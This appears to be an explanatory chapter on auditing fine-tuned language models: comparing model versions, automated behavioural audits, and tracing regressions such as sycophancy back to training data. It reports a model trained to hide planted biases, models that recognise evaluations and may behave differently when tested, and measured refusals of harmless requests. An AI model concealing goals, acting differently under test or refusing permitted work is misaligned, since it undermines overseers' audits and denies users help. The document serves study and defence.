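These features need careful interpretation for two other reasons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments on toy models with known differences. A pattern that researchers had attributed to differences between models appeared with a dictionary of 1,024 features but not with one of 4,096, so it came at least partly from how the dictionary learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning itself produced a feature. One remedy is to retrain the dictionary in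 stages, changing the data and the model separately, to see which one makes a feature appear.

Crosscoders take more work than activation differences. Kassem and colleagues trained theirs on about 200 million tokens. But crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) showed in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. This matters when a company replaces a model instead of fine-tuning it.

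### Tokens that became more likely

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for changes in these scores on ordinary text. For a token v that could follow a text x, the change is

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ,new(x) − ℓᵥ,old(x)

where ℓ is the score. With the recommended settings, the method reads the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then lists the tokens that it noted most often. A word can move from the 5,000th most likely to the 500th without ever appearing in an answer, so the list can reveal a tendency that sampled answers do not.

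Kocher and colleagues' method worked better than activation differences when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. It found more relevant tokens at every ratio they tried, up to two ordinary texts for each training document. It also led to better guesses from the same kind of agent.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 biases. Researchers had trained it to hold false beliefs about which answers earn high scores in training (for instance, that recipes should contain chocolate) and then trained it to hide them. A single pass over ordinary text turned up tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. In earlier audits of similar models, some teams had failed even after tens of hours of work.

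However, Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to work out what the model does with it. Some other matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are so common that they would be poor clues. The method also requires access to the token scores, which customers of a commercial model often don't have. Both versions must also split text into tokens the same way.

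The choice of text matters here as much as the choice of prompts does elsewhere. Running the comparison on Spanish or multilingual text turned up the names of colours, which related to a bias that applied only to answers in Spanish. The travel company could therefore run the comparison on medical text. If training on hotel descriptions had made words such as "relax" and "harmless" more likely there, the company would know to write new tests about symptoms.

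### Agents that look for differences

An agent can choose each question based on the previous answers instead of working through a fixed set of prompts. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes an agent that questions models for up to ten rounds. The researchers ran it from 50 different starting points for each comparison. At the end, the agent must either report a difference that it has tested rigorously, with evidence, or report that it found none. The second option matters because an agent that had to report a difference might present chance variation as one. Spot checks supported the differences it found between several pairs of models.

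*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* asks the fine-tuned model how its behaviour on a given subject differs from the original's. A developer should treat the answer as a suggestion to test, because models did no better than chance when Chen and colleagues asked them to predict how they would change. Describing a change that has already happened may be easier.

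Anthropic uses agents on a much larger scale to compare releases. In each investigation for the Opus 4.8 system card's audit, an investigator model received one of about 1,300 scenario descriptions and tried to draw out revealing behaviour. It could write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Some scenarios gave the tested model real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model then scored the tested model's behaviour on several dozen measures, such as deceiving the user and taking reckless actions. Two different investigator models each worked through all the scenarios, for a total of about 2,600 investigations of each Claude model.

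Every version is tested on the same scenarios, so the scores show how behaviour changes between releases. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures, including honesty and unnecessary refusals. Changing the investigator never reversed a significant difference between models. But the judge scores only the behaviours on its list, and none of the published measures covers business skill. Vending-Bench 2 was needed to detect the loss of negotiating ability after Anthropic removed the business training.

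Later assessments have found regressions as well as improvements. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model flattered users much less than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more likely to be discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It was also somewhat easier to mislead with harmful system prompts. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that overall misaligned behaviour got slightly worse on the automated audit.

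The most serious doubt about these audits is whether a model behaves the same way when it can detect that it is being tested. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely transcripts were to be evaluations, the model easily distinguished fully simulated scenarios from 89 real work sessions inside the company. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 distinguished real data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for Opus 4.7.

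A change in a model's ability to recognise tests can distort a comparison between versions. Suppose both versions misbehave in 10 per cent of situations they take to be real and in 2 per cent of those they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 40 per cent of the tests and the new one 70 per cent, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 6.8 to 4.4 per cent, although users would see no improvement.

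Anthropic found some evidence that recognising a test has only a small effect on a model's behaviour. When its researchers altered the activations of Opus 4.8 to suppress signs that it recognised a test, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. More realistic scenarios may also help, since Opus 4.8 had more difficulty recognising tests that continued real coding sessions on an isolated computer. But those transcripts consisted almost entirely of text from the real sessions, which may have hidden the artificial part at the end.

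## Tracing a regression back to the training data

A developer who has found a regression still has to work out what caused it. Chianti could rule out most edits because a failing test never used them, but every training example can affect every answer. The developer therefore has to run experiments to find the data that caused the regression, or estimate which examples are most likely to have caused it.

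### Bisecting a history

Programmers usually start with the order of the changes. Git, a widely used system for recording versions of a program, has a command called bisect that uses binary search to find the commit that introduced a fault. Suppose a program worked 1,024 commits ago and fails now. The programmer tests the version halfway between. If it fails, one of the first 512 commits introduced the fault, and if it passes, one of the last 512 did. Each test halves the number of commits that could be responsible, so ten tests are enough.

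The search can be faster if some commits are more likely than others to have introduced the bug. In the three large systems that *BISCEPTER* (2026) covers, the most recent 0.69 per cent of commits had introduced half the bugs. Using such patterns to choose each test cut the number of tests by about a quarter on average.

### Delta debugging

Bisection fails when a fault needs two changes together, or when the changes have no useful order. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced delta debugging for these cases. It treats the difference between the working and failing versions as a set of edits, and in its simplest form works as follows:

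1. Split the edits into two halves, and test the old program with each half applied.
2. If one half causes the failure, discard the other and split again.
3. If neither half does, the failure needs edits from both. Search each half in turn, with the whole of the other half applied.
4. Stop when each search is down to a single edit.

In one of Zeller's examples there are eight edits, and the program fails only if it contains both 3 and 6.

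| Test | Edits applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Pass, so the failure needs both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | Pass |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5 to 8 | Fail |
| 5 | 3 and 5 to 8 | Fail, so edit 3 is needed |
| 6 | 1 to 4, 5 and 6 | Fail |
| 7 | 1 to 4 and 5 | Pass, so edit 6 is needed |

*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes a later version that splits the edits into smaller pieces when tests of larger ones are inconclusive. Its result is 1-minimal, meaning that the failure disappears if the programmer removes any one of the remaining edits. For n edits it needs log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst, which for 1,024 edits is between ten and about a million. On a release of the debugger GDB with 178,000 changed lines in 8,721 edits, it found the one edit that caused the failure in 470 tests. When the researchers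 grouped edits to the same function, it needed only 97.

Cleve and Zeller also argue that analysis can rule out a cause, but proving one requires a test. To show that an edit caused a failure, the programmer has to remove the edit and check that the failure disappears. The equivalent for a language model is to retrain it without the suspect data.

### Ten training runs, if all goes well

Suppose a developer divides a fine-tuning dataset into 1,024 batches, one of which makes the model sycophantic. The same search can find that batch in about ten training runs. Each test consists of training the old model on some of the batches and measuring its sycophancy. Data has one advantage over code, because a model can train on any subset, whereas most combinations of GDB's edits did not produce a program that could be tested.

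But the result of a training run can depend on the random seed. Suppose the batch responsible causes the regression in only 80 per cent of the runs that include it. At each step, there is a 50 per cent chance that the tested half contains the batch, and if it does, a 20 per cent chance that the run shows no regression. The search therefore has a 10 per cent chance of going the wrong way at each step, and the chance of getting all ten steps right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Training three times at each step, and choosing the tested half if any run shows the regression, raises this to 96 per cent but takes up to 30 runs. Software engineers have the same problem with flaky tests. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that the classical method assumes an input either always reproduces the failure or never does, and proposes variants for inputs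 that reproduce it only sometimes.

The search also works poorly when many batches each contribute a little. If 100 batches each add 0.03 percentage points of sycophancy, the total rise is 3 points, but each quarter of the data would produce a rise of only about 0.75 points, which could easily be mistaken for benign drift. In the extreme case where the failure appears only when every batch is included, Zeller's method takes nearly two tests per batch, or about 2,000 training runs.

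A developer who saved the model regularly during training can bisect the saved versions without retraining anything. This shows when the behaviour appeared, but the batch that pushed it over a threshold may only be the last of many that contributed. With 150 examples, training takes little enough compute that a team can search the data directly by retraining on subsets, but with hundreds of thousands, the developer first needs a shorter list of examples that may be responsible.

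### Patterns that nobody meant to teach

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one tool to find unintended behaviours and another to trace them to the training data. The paper studies post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets, or chunks, for this stage, each with its own purpose. A model can learn accidental patterns in a chunk along with the intended lesson.

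The first tool, SURF, needs a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It then searches for prompts that cause it:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes drawn at random, such as "uses formal vocabulary".
2. The tested model answers them, and a judge scores from 0 to 100 how badly each answer shows the failure.
3. Attributes from the highest-scoring prompts become likelier choices in the next round, for up to about 20 rounds.

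The table shows how many of the 75 prompts from each search really did cause the failure.

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

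These figures measure how easily the search found failures, not how often users would see them. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the failures in Claude models much rarer. Still, some of the prompts that triggered failures were very ordinary. Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?", so a test with only the second wording would have missed the fault.

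The second tool, TURF, needs the training data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has published all of its training data. A language model first lists ten short attributes for each training prompt and each response. Given a bad answer, TURF picks out the attributes most responsible for the failure and finds the 1,000 training responses that match them most closely. It then counts which attributes are common in the prompts for those responses. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded questions that had nothing to do with programming. For this failure, 831 of the 1,000 matching responses came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

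Such counts show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested two patterns by retraining. About 250 examples had taught Tülu 3 to reject questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had also started to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training with fewer of these examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples that accepted true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims. Removing the larger dataset that taught the model to push back against users also helped, so the fault did not come from the 250 examples alone.

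The other pattern was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often added to its answers to two-part mathematics problems. The phrase followed 93 per cent of such problems in the training data. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data and retrained the model, the model never produced it. These two results are good evidence that the training data caused the behaviour. The link between formal language and code is plausible but has not been tested in this way.

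### Estimating influence without retraining

Other methods score each training example using the model's own calculations. The classic one is the influence function, a refinement of the gradient overlap that Garima, Liu and colleagues used. If φ measures the behaviour and L(z) is the loss on training example z, the estimated effect of giving z slightly more weight is

I(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces the estimate in directions where changing the parameters would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data.

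Influence functions usually start from a single answer, so they tend to pick training examples that share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (*Concept Influence*, 2026) replaced the answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". They also tested a much simpler score, which only measures how far an example's activations point in that direction. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function.

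To check the scores, they removed the examples that each method ranked highest from four half-flawed datasets, then retrained a Qwen model on the rest. This substantially reduced the evil trait on every dataset, and the concept-based version did better than ordinary influence functions. The quick score sometimes failed completely when the data was only distantly related to the trait, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

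Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, gives reasons for caution about gradient attribution. A standard check of its accuracy needs hundreds of retraining runs, which is practical only for small models. In Nautiyal's tests, it was no better at finding planted backdoors and mislabelled examples than ranking examples by gradient size.

### Probing preference data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a more realistic test, because nobody had planted the fault. Before training on preference data, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests even when they included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Afterwards it often complied with these requests, but still refused them without the instruction.

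The researchers took 150 such requests and averaged the difference between the old model's activations on the new, compliant answer and on the old refusal. This gave a direction b for the change. For each training example they computed a similar difference d between the preferred and the rejected answer, and ranked the examples by

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

In the top examples, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The researchers removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 examples and retrained the model from the version before preference training. This cut harmful answers by 63 per cent, more than removing the same number chosen by a judge model or by gradients, and did not worsen results on tests of mathematics, instruction-following and excessive refusal. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500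 for the judge. When the researchers removed fewer examples, the other two methods sometimes did better.

### When deleting the flagged data changes nothing

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried several of these methods on broader habits. They trained an adapter on about 25,000 examples to turn a partly trained OLMo 3 model into an assistant, then looked for the data behind seven behaviours, including using bold text, arguing both sides and telling users that their feelings were valid. They removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 per cent of examples and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent did not make the model say it less.

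The methods had some use. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless examples and removed half of the mixture in different ways.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Flawed examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Gradient influence | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
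| Probe trained on the behaviour | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.00% |

Gradient influence found more of the flawed examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples it found helped much less. Counting the bad examples a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for removing them and retraining the model.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the seven habits as part of an assistant persona, which almost any assistant training would bring out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of them. Refusal was the clear exception. It did not increase after training on code, and removing the flagged data did reduce it. Goodfire's success also concerned refusals, so it may not extend to other behaviours. Narrow fine-tuning of a finished assistant is probably closer to the financial mixture, where one kind of data causes the change.

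If fine-tuning often strengthens a persona that already exists, part of the cause lies in earlier training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for this cause. They identified 23 internal features that made four open models misaligned when strengthened, then ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces.

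Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 pages strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not reliably make the models misaligned. Even after Vetter and colleagues turned pages into questions and answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.58 per cent, in a model that was incoherent 32 per cent of the time. Training on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote on the same themes raised the rate to 10.42 per cent with little incoherence, compared with 3.96 per cent for pairs based on random pages. So both the themes and the form of the text matter. The researchers had to use a public collection of web pages because the models' real training data is secret, and therefore cannot show that these pages created the features.

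### When the model writes its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, removing one early answer from the training data would slightly change the model, which would change the later answers it writes and is trained on. A developer therefore cannot delete one example and hold the rest of the data fixed.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting with a planted habit. A small Qwen model earned extra reward early in training for using the made-up word "QZXBT", which a short warm-up had taught it to associate with another made-up word. The cause of the habit was known from a closely matched earlier experiment, in which leaving out the answers that earned the extra reward reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out as many other answers had no effect.

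About 40 per cent of the training answers picked by gradient methods were responsible for the habit, compared with 9 per cent by chance. Ranking answers by gradient size alone, with no information about the habit, did about as well. Both approaches had only identified the steps at which the model learned something, and within those steps they did no better than chance at picking the responsible answers.

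Scoring each answer separately gave unstable results. For one trained model, the AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.624 on one set of answers and 0.526 on a fresh set. The habit appeared in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of test answers with three seeds. The experiment used one small model and one artificial word, but the results are a good reason to distrust any attribution that is based on a single run.

Tracing a behaviour to a reward may be easier than tracing it to individual answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality later accounted for 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training answers to the same tasks with and without such words, and found that the reward for sounding nerdy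 favoured answers with them in 76.2 per cent of datasets. The habit had spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI also found it in model-written examples used for later fine-tuning. The account reports no experiment that retrained a model without the reward, but the evidence is unusually specific. Dishonesty would be much harder to trace this way because it is harder to count than a word.

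### Choosing a repair and testing it again

Once a developer has a likely cause, there are several ways to repair the model.

| Repair | Evidence that it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the data and retrain | Cut harmful answers by 63% for Goodfire, but did little for most habits that Rosser and Lee studied | Loses whatever else the data taught |
| Rewrite the data and retrain | Removed a stock phrase for Murray and colleagues, but removing bold text from the data had no effect on Rosser and Lee's model | The new text can carry patterns of its own |
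| Add counterexamples | Reduced false denials for Murray and colleagues | Can overcorrect, or fade with later training |
| Restore the earlier version | Brings back the old weights exactly | Loses the update's improvements |

Relabelling is a form of rewriting that suits preference data. When Goodfire's researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the flagged examples, harmful answers fell by 78 per cent, but mathematics scores also fell slightly. Removing all the examples written by the four worst of 20 source models reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent without lowering mathematics scores. If a developer uses a language model to rewrite the data, that model can pass on traits through text that looks harmless.

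The first three repairs all produce new weights from a new combination of data, so they need a full round of testing, as the loss of negotiating skill in Claude Opus 4.8 showed. Retraining from the version before the fault is usually safer than adding counterexamples to the faulty model, because that model may keep side effects that nobody has noticed.

Restoring the earlier version is the only repair that does not need a full round of testing. Its old test results still apply if the system prompt, tools and settings are unchanged, so a short check of these is enough. Changing the system prompt is quicker than retraining. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions, so the company used a system prompt instruction to suppress them in its coding tool. But a new instruction is part of the input to every request, so it needs testing too.

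A fault can disappear after retraining even if the developer removed the wrong data. Ye and colleagues found that some side effects did not reappear when they trained on the same data again. The developer should therefore also retrain on the unaltered dataset, and on one with the same number of examples removed at random, using several seeds for each. If the fault disappears from those models too, the flagged examples were probably not the cause, and the fault may return in the next training run.
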